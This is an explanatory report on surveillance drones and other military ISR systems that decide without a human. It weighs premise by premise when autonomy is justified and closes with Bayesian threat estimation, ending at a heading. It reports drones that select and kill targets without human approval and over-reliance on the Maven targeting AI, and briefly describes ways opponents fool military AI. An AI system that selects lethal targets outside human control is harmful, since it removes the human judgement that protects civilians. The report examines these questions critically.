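# Military Surveillance Systems That Decide Without a Human

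## What military surveillance systems do and which decisions they make

Armed forces search for and watch their opponents with aircraft, ships, satellites, ground sensors and people on foot. They call this work intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). It involves collecting information about an opponent or an area and turning it into something a commander can use. For most of ISR's history, people made every decision, from where to send a scout to how to interpret the scout's report. Some systems now choose on their own where to fly, which sensor to use and what to report.

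NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, an overview that the alliance updated in July 2025, distinguishes the three terms by time and purpose. Surveillance is persistent monitoring, such as an aircraft circling over a port for twelve hours and recording every ship that leaves. Reconnaissance answers one specific question, usually quickly, as when a drone flies past a bridge to find out whether it still stands. Analysts combine such observations with other information to produce intelligence, such as a judgement that the ships and the bridge together point to an attack next week.

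### The working cycle

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) gives the stages of the work standard names: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0, Intelligence* has a slightly different list, which ends with evaluation and feedback. *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Design for Great Power Competition* (Smagh, 2020), a report for the US Congress, gives an example of how the cycle starts. A commander wants control of the air, analysts realise that nobody has located one of the enemy's mobile air-defence systems, and the staff must find it.

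Tasking is the process of deciding which requests for information get a sensor. There are rarely enough sensors for every request, so collection managers, as the UK Ministry of Defence describes their work, rank the requests and assign sensors from the top of the list down until none are left. The remaining requests go unanswered unless an aircraft happens to pass the location on its way to a higher-priority task. Most tasking is done before a mission, but requests can also arrive during one, and handling these is called dynamic tasking. If the only suitable aircraft is busy elsewhere, somebody has to judge whether the new task justifies interrupting the current one.

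During collection, the choice of sensor depends on what the target is doing. Radar designed to detect movement can find a moving tank, but a parked one calls for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes gathered along the flight path. An infrared sensor can detect the tank's engine if it is warm, and a receiver can pick up its radio transmissions. When the target is an air-defence system, planners must also decide how close to go, since the system is built to shoot down aircraft.

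Processing turns raw signals into a usable form, such as echoes into a track on a map. At this stage, a person or software also decides what to keep. Most platforms collect far more data than anyone requested, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that staff tend to discard the surplus before anyone knows its value.

Exploitation is the stage at which a person or a program decides what an observation is and what it means. The British note divides the first decision into four increasingly specific levels. An object might be detected as something present, recognised as a motor vehicle, classified as a car, and identified by make and model. What the observation means depends on context. For example, an operator who sees a tank driving south and knows that friendly troops are one kilometre further south concludes that the tank is advancing on them and already has them in range.

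Dissemination determines who receives the result, in what form and how soon. An analyst can report it by telephone, or software can publish an alert with no person involved. The stages do not have to run in order. If an image is blurred, the staff return to tasking to request another, and an aircraft with enough computing power on board can process and report data while it is still collecting more.

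### Five kinds of decision

These stages describe an organisation of many people. For a single machine, it is more useful to list the decisions it might have to make alone. Nearly all of them fall into five kinds: where to go, how to use its sensors, how to classify what it detects, whether to follow it, and whom to tell.

A poor choice of where to go usually wastes time. For example, the aircraft may search an empty valley while the launcher sits in the next one, and another request goes unanswered because the aircraft is in use. Exposure, in which the opponent detects or otherwise compromises the surveillance craft, is worse. The craft may be lost, and even if it survives, the opponent has learned what the other side is looking for and can move it. The UK Ministry of Defence counts escalation and this kind of counter-detection among the risks of collection, and a route that strays over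 a border can cause both.

Mistakes about how to sense are harder to notice. A radar that detects movement doesn't show a parked launcher, and staff may wrongly conclude from the empty screen that nothing is there. A radar also has to transmit, which may reveal the aircraft, whereas a camera only receives.

Misidentifying an object can lead to wrong decisions about what to attack. Mistaking a decoy for a launcher draws aircraft, and perhaps bombs, to a wooden mock-up. Mistaking a civilian lorry for a launcher puts the driver in danger. A launcher mistaken for a lorry is left in place and can fire at the next aircraft that flies over.

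A system that follows one object neglects others. An aircraft that tracks the wrong vehicle for an hour leaves the rest of its area unwatched, and if it lets the right vehicle go, it may have to start the search again. The system also decides whom to tell about what it detects. If it tells too few people, somebody goes without a warning, but reporting everything to everyone makes the warning hard to find among the other messages. Planners therefore agree in advance which detections a sensor should broadcast. A report is difficult to retract once other people have acted on it.

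Routing and sensing errors mostly hurt the side that owns the aircraft. But a wrong identification can lead someone with a weapon to kill a bystander, even though the aircraft that supplied it was unarmed.

### Automation, autonomy and the place of the human

A machine can act in any of these five ways without choosing anything. Automation is a fixed response to an event that somebody foresaw. British planners write such responses into "contracts" before take-off, and either a crew or a computer can carry them out. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence, a radar aircraft notifies a protected unit of anything that approaches within five kilometres, and a second aircraft with a video camera then investigates.

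Autonomy is a system's ability to choose among actions, within limits its operators set, in situations they did not specify one by one. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, defines it more broadly, to include automatic action as well as action that is "self-governing" within programmed boundaries. The narrower definition is more useful here, although automatic action can be hard to distinguish from choice when the list of fixed responses is long enough. A workable test is whether anyone decided beforehand what the machine would do in the particular case.

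The usual phrases for the human's role come from the debate about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, defines three categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, an operator can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The US directive behind these categories does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only watches, but the phrases are easy enough to adapt to surveillance. A person approves each action (in), watches and can stop the system (on), or has no chance to intervene in time (out). A system can move between these categories without any change in its design. For example, an operator with a stop button is on the loop only while the signal gets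 through and there is time to press the button.

None of this vocabulary is fixed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026 that writers on the subject routinely conflate the official categories. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it annually after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

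A surveillance system can leave some functions to the computer while a person stays in the loop for others, so it may be at several levels of autonomy at once. The Pentagon paid for many studies that tried to define such levels, but the Defense Science Board reviewed them and advised the department to abandon the idea. The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), allows for this mixture. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets by itself and brings them to an operator's attention, provided that the operator decides which ones to engage. The operator could therefore have no part in the search and identification that lead up to that decision.

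### How machines took over parts of the cycle

Automation began with the simplest work in the cycle. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low UDR*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the example of satellites that photographed the ground on film. They needed little from people beyond checks on their condition and an occasional change of tasking. The satellites automated collection and almost nothing else. People picked the targets, developed the film and studied the pictures.

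Schaffner explains that systems of this sort came early because automation is easiest when collection needs little feedback along the way and the question is narrow. A few measurements can settle whether a vehicle is at a given place, but not what is going on there, which is the sort of thing commanders use streaming drone video to find out. He concludes that such open-ended watching will continue to need people. That conclusion predates recent AI models, but his ordering of easy and hard tasks still fits the history.

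The next change was to let software redirect the sensors. *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes a traditional system in which staff planned collection largely by hand on a 24-hour cycle and improvised when something came up between plans. Newman and DeSena's employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, began work on an alternative in 2001. In a closed loop, software combines incoming observations into an estimate of the situation, works out which further observations would be most valuable given the commander's priorities, sends aircraft and sensors to get them, and repeats the process with the new data. The formal model has four parts. The *states* are the facts of interest, such as whether a target is present, where it is, and what type it is. *Measurements* reveal the states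 imperfectly. *Actions*, such as turning an aircraft or a radar, change what the system can measure next, and a *reward* assigns a value to the result.

In this loop, Newman and DeSena note, a sensor manager improves its information about a process that it does not influence. A thermostat, by contrast, changes the temperature it measures. Assuming that the sensor has no influence is reasonable when the target is unaware of it, but the assumption fails when a radar crew notices the aircraft and switches off its radar.

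The laboratory progressed gradually, and the tests that the two engineers describe took place in simulation. The prototype of 2003 to 2006 relied on a static prediction of what data fusion would produce, so it did not fully close the loop. Its successor, finished in 2009, closed the loop for a modest number of aircraft and targets, and followed vehicles through a simulated district of Baghdad. The software decided where the aircraft went and how they used their sensors, but not which aircraft to commit.

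Another project at the same laboratory moved these decisions to the vehicles. *Organic Persistent Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Scheidt, 2012) describes OPISR, a software and radio package that engineers could add to existing drones, boats and ground sensors. A soldier uses a handheld device to state a need, such as "patrol these roads" or a request for an alert whenever a threat comes within a certain distance. The soldier does not choose a vehicle and need not know that one is nearby. The software sends the information if it already exists; otherwise, the vehicles decide among themselves which of them will move to get it.

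Every device in the network, including the handhelds, stores "beliefs", for instance that a target was at a certain grid square at a certain time. When two beliefs conflict, the simplest rule is to keep the more recent one. Devices exchange beliefs when they come into radio contact, starting with the most important, and no central computer settles conflicts. To steer a vehicle, the software treats each belief as the source of an attracting or repelling field, evaluates all the fields at the vehicle's present position, and moves the vehicle along the resulting slope. Vehicles steered by such methods are known to get stuck where the forces balance, or to swing back and forth. The designers dealt with this by letting the fields change over time and by making each vehicle's presence alter them.

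In OPISR, only a human can enter a mission-level goal, and a direct human command always overrides the vehicle's own plan. A human is therefore in the loop for the purpose of the mission and, while the radio works, on the loop for where the vehicle goes. If the radio fails, the device carries on with the tasks it already has, and the human is out of the loop for where it goes. The software keeps passing information to soldiers even after a pilot has taken over the flying.

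In September 2011 the laboratory demonstrated OPISR with more than 12 uncrewed vehicles and ground sensors, which served three people standing in for soldiers, two on land and one on the water. The demonstration is thin evidence of how the software would perform in a war. The US military did not adopt OPISR as a funded programme at the time, according to *Researchers Advance Autonomous ISR Technology*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. A later Navy demonstration did use OPISR technology to share information among a swarm of uncrewed boats, while NASA software made each boat's individual decisions. Scheidt compared the system's intelligence to that of a sheepdog, which can follow simple commands without constant supervision but does not understand their purpose. He thought the main limit was the vehicle's ability to see and understand its surroundings.

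### A patrol that loses its link

An imaginary patrol involves all five decisions. A commander plans to send aircraft across a range of hills tomorrow and suspects that mobile air-defence radars are hidden there. The commander doesn't know how many there are, where they are, or whether they transmit constantly or only occasionally. An unarmed, uncrewed aircraft goes to find out, carrying a camera and a receiver that picks up radar signals. Its orders are to search the hills, report any radar, keep out of a strip along the border and return with fuel in reserve. An operator at base watches its progress and can redirect it at any point, so a human is on the loop.

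Forty minutes into a flight, a surveillance aircraft loses its communications link. The cause could be jamming, a ridge or a faulty antenna, and nothing on board can determine which. Shortly afterwards, the aircraft's receiver picks up a faint pulse from the next valley, which might come from an air-defence radar or from something harmless.

The automated response to losing contact is to fly home. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base among the proven functions of uncrewed aircraft in 2012. This protects the aircraft, but it ends the search just as the search has turned something up. An autonomous aircraft could instead fly closer for a better reading, at the risk of exposure, or keep its distance. It could go on listening or turn the camera on the valley. It would have to decide whether one faint pulse is enough to call the source an air-defence radar and, if the source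 moves, whether to follow it or finish searching the hills. It would also have to decide whether to turn back until it regains contact and can report what it has, or wait until it lands to report. A minute earlier the operator could have overruled any of these choices, but now the only human instructions still in force are the ones the aircraft took off with.

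## The case for deciding without a human, premise by premise

The case for letting the aircraft over the hills carry on alone has five premises:

1. The threat is uncertain and changes during the mission.
2. The right action depends on what the system has just sensed.
3. A human often cannot decide in time, because links fail, events are fast or operators are too few.
4. Rules fixed before launch do worse than adapting.
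5. The machine's errors cost less than the delay or inaction they replace.

The conclusion is that the system should decide and adapt alone.

Kott (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, made an early version of this case in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. Soldiers already found it a burden to manage their drones and ground robots, and he expected opponents to interfere with radio links. He argued that future collectors would therefore have to plan their own routes and observations from the mission and intent soldiers gave them. He was writing about 2035 to 2050, and he admitted that the AI of 2018 could not cope with a real battlefield.

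A premise can be true of one decision, such as which valley to search, and false of another, such as how to classify a faint pulse.

### A threat that changes during the mission

In Ukraine, both sides change their equipment and methods within weeks. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army Research Centre study. In 2023, small attack drones worked mainly on two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers along the front no longer covered the whole range. Both armies also try to deceive sensors. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that mask heat.

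Most of this change happens between missions, though, so an armed force can handle it by updating software before the next flight. The argument applies only to change that happens within minutes, during a flight. Mobile air defences do change that fast, since a crew can switch off its radar or drive away. But an aircraft that only has to photograph a bridge can fly a fixed route.

A search should clearly respond to what it finds. Before the aircraft picked up the pulse, there was no reason to search the next valley rather than another, and afterwards there was. But a person at base could have redirected the aircraft if the signal got through, and so could a rule written before take-off. The machine has to choose only if the person would be too late and the rule isn't good enough.

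### How often links fail

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports statistics he kept during six months with a Ukrainian attack-drone team. The pilots steered by radio, watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. Only 43 per cent of sorties hit their target. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about accounted for about 3 per cent more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3.

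More than a third of the flights failed because of trouble with the radio link. That rate doesn't apply directly to surveillance aircraft. The drones on these flights had cheap analogue radios and flew close to the ground, where hills and buildings block the signal, and commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running. But the count leaves out sorties the team declined because it expected interference.

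Links can also fail without any action by the enemy. On the night of 14 October 2026, a Ukrainian drone unit flying reconnaissance noticed a fault in its terminal for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. SpaceX had imposed a speed limit of about 160 kilometres per hour without warning, and terminals that moved faster lost their connection. The crew first blamed the weather, a soldier recalled in *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars.

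Many links failed at lower speeds. A defence ministry source gave a range of 72 to 161 kilometres per hour (UA.News, *Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason for Starlink disruption*, 2026). One Ukrainian corps told Reuters that connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour (*Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen*, 2026). A drone at those speeds covers roughly 300 to 670 metres before the picture returns. Accounts differ on how long the limit lasted. The Greek article says SpaceX lifted it after a week, but a Vietnamese report describes pilots still losing their connections on 23 October (Báo Mới, *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'*, 2026).

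*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an August report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on such experience to advise the US military to plan on most of its future operations being in contested environments, where an opponent can jam links, mislead sensors or attack the craft, and where connectivity will be poor or nonexistent. Autonomous systems could then keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operators. This is a prudent assumption rather than a measured rate, and companies including the defence contractor Leidos and Primer AI helped fund the report. Daniels also thinks the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops would need to trust it. He wants the military to settle who holds authority over these systems and to test them in conditions they did not meet in training.

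### Ways to keep a person in the decision

An armed force that expects to lose its links has several options short of letting the machine decide. Jajcay notes, for example, that a second drone hovering between the pilot and the craft can act as a relay and strengthen the signal. But every craft that uses the relay then depends on it. Some Ukrainian units used a single drone with a Starlink terminal to pass signals to a group of others, and an officer told Politico that the speed limit stopped those operations too, according to Antena 3's *Ucrainenii spun că oprirea sau restricționarea Starlink echivalează cu „un atac nuclear”*. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters that radio and mobile-phone networks were expensive substitutes with long delays and would be hard to expand, Báo Mới reported.

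Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link and cannot be jammed. Steckler describes a growing number of drones in Ukraine that trail a cable back to the pilot, so engineers there have responded to jamming partly by strengthening human control. But ten kilometres of cable roughly doubles the price of a drone, according to Jajcay, and the cable can tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, as surveillance aircraft constantly do. It works better for a drone that lands beside a road and waits hours for a vehicle to pass.

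Delayed reporting dates back at least to the Vietnam War. Through much of that war, US analysts could not study what a reconnaissance aircraft had collected until it landed, according to Kemp's *Rethinking the Information Paradigm* (2018). The manufacturer BAE Systems outlined a modern version in *The value of autonomous ISR* (2025). Its drones would receive a patrol area before take-off and transmit only to confirm that they had survived, report a detection or answer their control station. They would normally hand over their data and collect new orders when they returned to refuel. BAE Systems presents this as a concept, without trial results. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells AI for disconnected equipment, describes a similar arrangement in which a device that loses its link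 keeps analysing with its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns.

Delay does little harm to a map of fixed defences, but it could make a report on a mobile radar worthless, because the crew may have moved the radar before the aircraft lands.

Waiting does almost no harm when the interruption is short. A surveillance aircraft at a safe height can circle for 20 seconds and get instructions when the link returns, although an interceptor chasing another drone cannot. Turning back protects the aircraft but abandons the rest of the search. Staying on the ground is safer still, and the reconnaissance unit that noticed the Starshield fault avoided losses and warned others not to launch. According to Báo Mới, another unit lost drones worth more than a million dollars and then suspended operations for three days, which halted its attacks on Russian command posts and fuel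 depots.

None of these options is much use when the gap is long, the information goes stale quickly and the commander badly needs the result. Those conditions do occur together, but in far fewer missions than "links fail" suggests.

### Fast events and too few operators

Even a perfect link doesn't help if the person at the other end is busy or slow. A human decision arrives in time only if

*link delay + wait for an operator + time to decide ≤ time available.*

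Better radios reduce the link delay and more operators reduce the wait, but neither makes a person think faster. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the difference.

Suppose a decision needs 20 seconds of attention and each craft raises one every 4 minutes. Each craft then takes up a twelfth of an operator's time, so one operator can handle at most 12. The practical limit is lower, because decisions sometimes bunch together. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 seconds with six craft, 30 seconds with nine and 110 seconds with eleven. A second operator doubles the maximum to 24 craft. Software that settles two out of three decisions raises one operator's maximum to 36, but the software is then making most of the decisions.

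Now suppose the decision has to come within 10 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds is too late even with only one craft, a perfect link and nothing else to do, so hiring more operators would not help.

So far, armed forces have mostly dealt with the shortage by finding more people. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in use in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise observes that drones have increased the war's need for people, including pilots, electronic-warfare teams and imagery analysts. Training pilots takes time. According to Jajcay, a basic course for Ukrainian pilots lasts about five weeks, and proficiency can take months.

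The best evidence about speed comes from defence against incoming weapons. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which may hit only seconds after the radar warning. Surveillance rarely requires such fast decisions. An aircraft usually has minutes to decide which valley to search next, although it has only seconds to evade a missile or keep its camera on a vehicle that is about to disappear among trees.

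### Fixed rules and adaptation

In theory, the best adaptive plan does at least as well on average as the best plan fixed before launch, because a system that can respond to its observations can also ignore them and follow the fixed plan. This holds only if the system has the right probabilities and works out its responses correctly.

Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, imagines what happens when drones cannot adapt. A commander launches 800 drones, and after 18 minutes Russian jamming cuts them off from the distant computers that coordinate them. They keep following their programmed instructions while the Russian artillery moves, and end up attacking places that the guns have left. The scenario is plausible but invented. It also counts against designs in which drones need a radio link to adapt.

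A 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, gives a more solid figure. AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remained imprecise. This is good evidence for putting some of the steering on board, but little evidence for letting a machine choose its mission, because a pilot can pick the target and leave the software to complete the approach. Direct comparisons of fixed and adaptive surveillance plans come mainly from simulation.

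The strongest reason for doubt is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concedes a serious case for military autonomy, but warns that nobody can reliably predict how machine-learning systems will behave outside their training conditions. In war, opponents create such conditions on purpose. Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. He adds that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

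An opponent can also exploit the adaptation. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns of attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI. In the hills, a crew could send out a few false pulses to draw the aircraft into range of a hidden launcher. That would not work against an aircraft flying a fixed route, but an opponent who has seen the route twice can hide when the aircraft is due.

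Planners can take a middle course between a fixed route and free choice by writing conditional instructions, like the British "contracts" for radar aircraft. They can instruct the craft to climb after five minutes of silence and return after fifteen. Such rules are easy to check and handle the situations the planners foresaw. Letting the craft adapt becomes worth the risks when there are too many possible situations to list.

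### The cost of errors and the cost of delay

Kott defended the last premise for software that fights malware on military computers. The software might delete something important or break the machine it was protecting. He argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an attacker could cause if the software did nothing. He also proposed letting the software take destructive action only on the computer it runs on, which would keep most of the damage from a mistake on the side that chose to run it.

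The same is true of most routing errors, but not of false identifications that reach someone with a weapon. It also matters whether the system could have waited. If the aircraft had 20 seconds to wait for an answer, acting without one is justified only if the machine's error would do less harm than using 20 seconds of fuel.

Omand expects machines to make fewer errors than people under fire, but he gives no measurements. Comparing the two would require a count of the harm each causes, and Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm at all.

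Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* discusses the American attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, a targeting system. After the strike, Maven's maker added a function to catch errors that human reviewers might miss. The case is a reason not to trust the software's output, but it also weakens the assumption that human review makes that output safe.

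### Necessary or merely advantageous

Supporters of autonomy, such as Kott (2018), often call it a necessity, and Omand describes the loss of moment-to-moment human control as a constraint imposed by the environment. But autonomy is necessary only when no human decision can arrive in time and every fallback, such as waiting, returning or following a written rule, would defeat the mission. Otherwise, it is at most an advantage. The machine may be cheaper, quicker or harder to detect. These are good reasons to want one, but a commander can weigh them against its risks and refuse.

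The need for an aircraft to decide alone also depends on the mission. A commander creates that need by sending the aircraft where its operator cannot reach it. The commander might instead request a satellite image, send a crewed aircraft or postpone the operation.

Ukraine is the best test of whether the need is general, and the evidence there suggests it is not. Jamming is intense and both sides have strong reasons to remove the pilot, yet Steckler found a pilot behind every system. Manufacturers there have added narrower functions, such as software that keeps a system on course towards a target the pilot has already selected. Ryan Blakeney argues in the Over The Horizon Journal for US Air Force units that assign their own surveillance missions, but he would still send complex questions to analysts in the rear when the connection allows, while processing urgent warnings at the front.

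### Opponents who may not keep a human in the loop

Some officials add that opponents will not keep a human in the loop, so a country that insists on one will lose. This became a public argument in Britain in 2026. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules for autonomous systems in February, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. A few months later, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose targets. Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that he always asks for a human in the loop but wants to be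 able to remove that person when required, since "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He now believes generative AI has changed this. Under his proposal, a commander would assign weights to considerations such as expected civilian casualties and confidence in the intelligence. The machine would apply them within seconds, and people could use its log to hold the commander accountable for the result. Omand sees no alternative because he thinks a treaty ban is unrealistic and, he writes, Russia and China have already fielded weapons that kill without a human decision, though he doesn't name any.

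Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, responded to Omand that AI merely processes data and can neither tell civilians from combatants nor judge whether a death is proportionate to a military gain. Vesti.bg, which published Cole's reply, also noted that Omand has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity businesses. Another critic, the lawyer Jessica Dorsey, warned that less human oversight would strain the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians, according to TecnoAndroid.

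The competitive premise is also doubtful. It assumes that the opponent drops the human first, but one of the earliest reported cases is Ukrainian. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test from about 2024 in which the drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. An opponent's indifference to human control also doesn't prove that giving it up brings an advantage, since a force without human checks might waste munitions on plywood decoys. Whether Britain would lose by keeping those checks depends on the evidence about links, speed and errors.

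The official wording has not changed so far. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, told Parliament that Britain would keep context-appropriate human involvement. Britain has also joined a United Nations consensus to prepare a new instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Meanwhile, the new government has raised its ambitions for military AI, and in response *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for firmer limits.

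All of this concerns weapons, and the British rule, as worded, does not require a person to approve an unarmed drone's route or camera angle. Most surveillance decisions therefore have no human-in-the-loop requirement that an opponent could exploit.

### Which decisions the argument supports

The argument is strongest for choosing a route. The best route depends on fresh observations, the aircraft has to fly somewhere while the link is down, and a mistake mostly harms its owner. The main exception is near a border, where a wrong turn can harm more than the aircraft, and a fixed prohibition handles that risk better than judgement. The argument is nearly as strong for choosing how to use the sensors. Turning a camera is quick, easy and reversible, although switching on a radar is riskier because it can reveal the aircraft.

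Whether the aircraft should decide for itself to follow something is harder to settle. A vehicle can vanish long before an operator replies, which favours letting the aircraft start a pursuit. That doesn't mean it should also decide how long to continue, since its orders can set a time limit so that one moving lorry doesn't use up the whole patrol.

An aircraft doesn't need much autonomy to decide whom to tell. With no link it can't tell anyone, and with a weak one it can follow a list of recipients that its operators wrote beforehand. Deciding whether to break radio silence or abandon the search to deliver a report is harder. BAE Systems' concept settles part of that decision in advance by having the drones transmit when they detect something.

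The argument supports letting the aircraft make only a provisional identification. The aircraft has to treat the faint pulse as a possible radar in order to decide what to do next, and nobody else needs to rely on that guess. Sending a label to people with weapons requires a working link, and the same link can often carry the recording to an analyst who checks it first. If only a short message will get through, the recipients can treat the label as unconfirmed. An aircraft that carries its own weapon, however, can act on a wrong label without a link.

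## How a machine represents a threat it is unsure about

An aircraft that makes a provisional identification usually records the uncertainty as a list of possible threats with a probability for each. Software updates the probabilities after every observation and uses them to choose the next action. Engineers call these probabilities beliefs, although they are only numbers in memory.

Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, apply the method to uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed ones. Each entry on their list is a threat prototype, a candidate model of how a threat behaves. The prototype gives the chance of each sensor reading near the threat and the chance of exposure. Their examples are a radar that transmits continuously, one that switches on now and then, and a site that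 only listens. They assume intelligence staff can supply the list before take-off.

### Chance, ignorance and threats on nobody's list

*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance. Even with a perfect model of a radar, nobody can say whether its next sweep will detect the aircraft. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more information could reduce, such as not knowing which known kind of radar stands on a hillside. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, adds *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right categories. It covers cases such as a radar that works in a way no analyst has thought of.

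Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. Similarly, an intermittent radar seems to switch on at random to anyone who doesn't have the crew's schedule. Chance and ignorance can also occur together. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (2025), the chance that a radar detects an aircraft depends partly on factors known on board, such as the aircraft's own position. It also depends on the radar's position and power, which can only be estimated, and on details of the radar's receiver that are unknown.

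Probability handles chance well if there are enough records to show how often each outcome occurs. It also handles ignorance well if the list of possible threats is complete and someone can say how often each kind of threat would produce each observation. It handles unlisted threats badly because the software has no entry to assign a probability to. Fauriat stresses that leaving out a threat does not widen the model's margin of error; the missing threat "does not appear at all" in the calculation.

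An opponent who tries to mislead the aircraft is harder to represent. Thrun, Gordon and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty*, describe a project for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aimed to let one operator control tens of vehicles. They judged the enemy's strategy to be the hardest source of uncertainty and left it out of the first two years of work. They expected human operators to adjust to it better than software. If analysts have foreseen a trick, they can add it to the list as another prototype, but otherwise it is an unlisted threat.

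### Three silent looks

For example, the patrol aircraft's camera might find an air-defence vehicle under netting. At first, the vehicle is equally likely to be a radar that is always on, an intermittent radar, or a passive site that listens for aircraft without sending out a beam. The aircraft points its receiver at the vehicle and detects no signal. The chance of this is 0.1 if the vehicle is the always-on radar, whose signal may be hidden by terrain or noise, 0.6 if it is the intermittent radar, and 0.9 if it is the passive site, whose crew occasionally uses a radio.

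Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each kind:

*new belief in a kind = (old belief × chance of the observation for that kind) ÷ (the sum of these products over all kinds)*

The beliefs before the first look are all one third, so they cancel out, and the new beliefs are in the proportion 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.9. These numbers add up to 1.6, and dividing each by 1.6 gives beliefs of about 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56. For the second look, the software multiplies these beliefs by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 again and rescales them to add up to one.

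| Silent looks so far | Always on | Intermittent | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.305 | 0.686 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.771 |

Two silent looks almost rule out the always-on radar, but silence is slow to separate an intermittent radar from a passive site because both are usually silent. A pulse on the fourth look would reverse their order, raising the belief in an intermittent radar to 0.54 and lowering the belief in a passive site to 0.46.

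The table assumes that the looks are independent of each other, given the kind of threat. This is doubtful for an intermittent radar. If the radar stays off for ten minutes at a time and the aircraft takes all three looks within one minute, the second and third looks add almost no information to the first. The chance that an intermittent radar produces three silent looks is then about 0.6 rather than 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the belief in it after the third look should be 0.45, about twice the figure in the table. Software that treats such looks as independent produces overconfident estimates, even if its arithmetic is correct.

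### Choosing an action when the state is known

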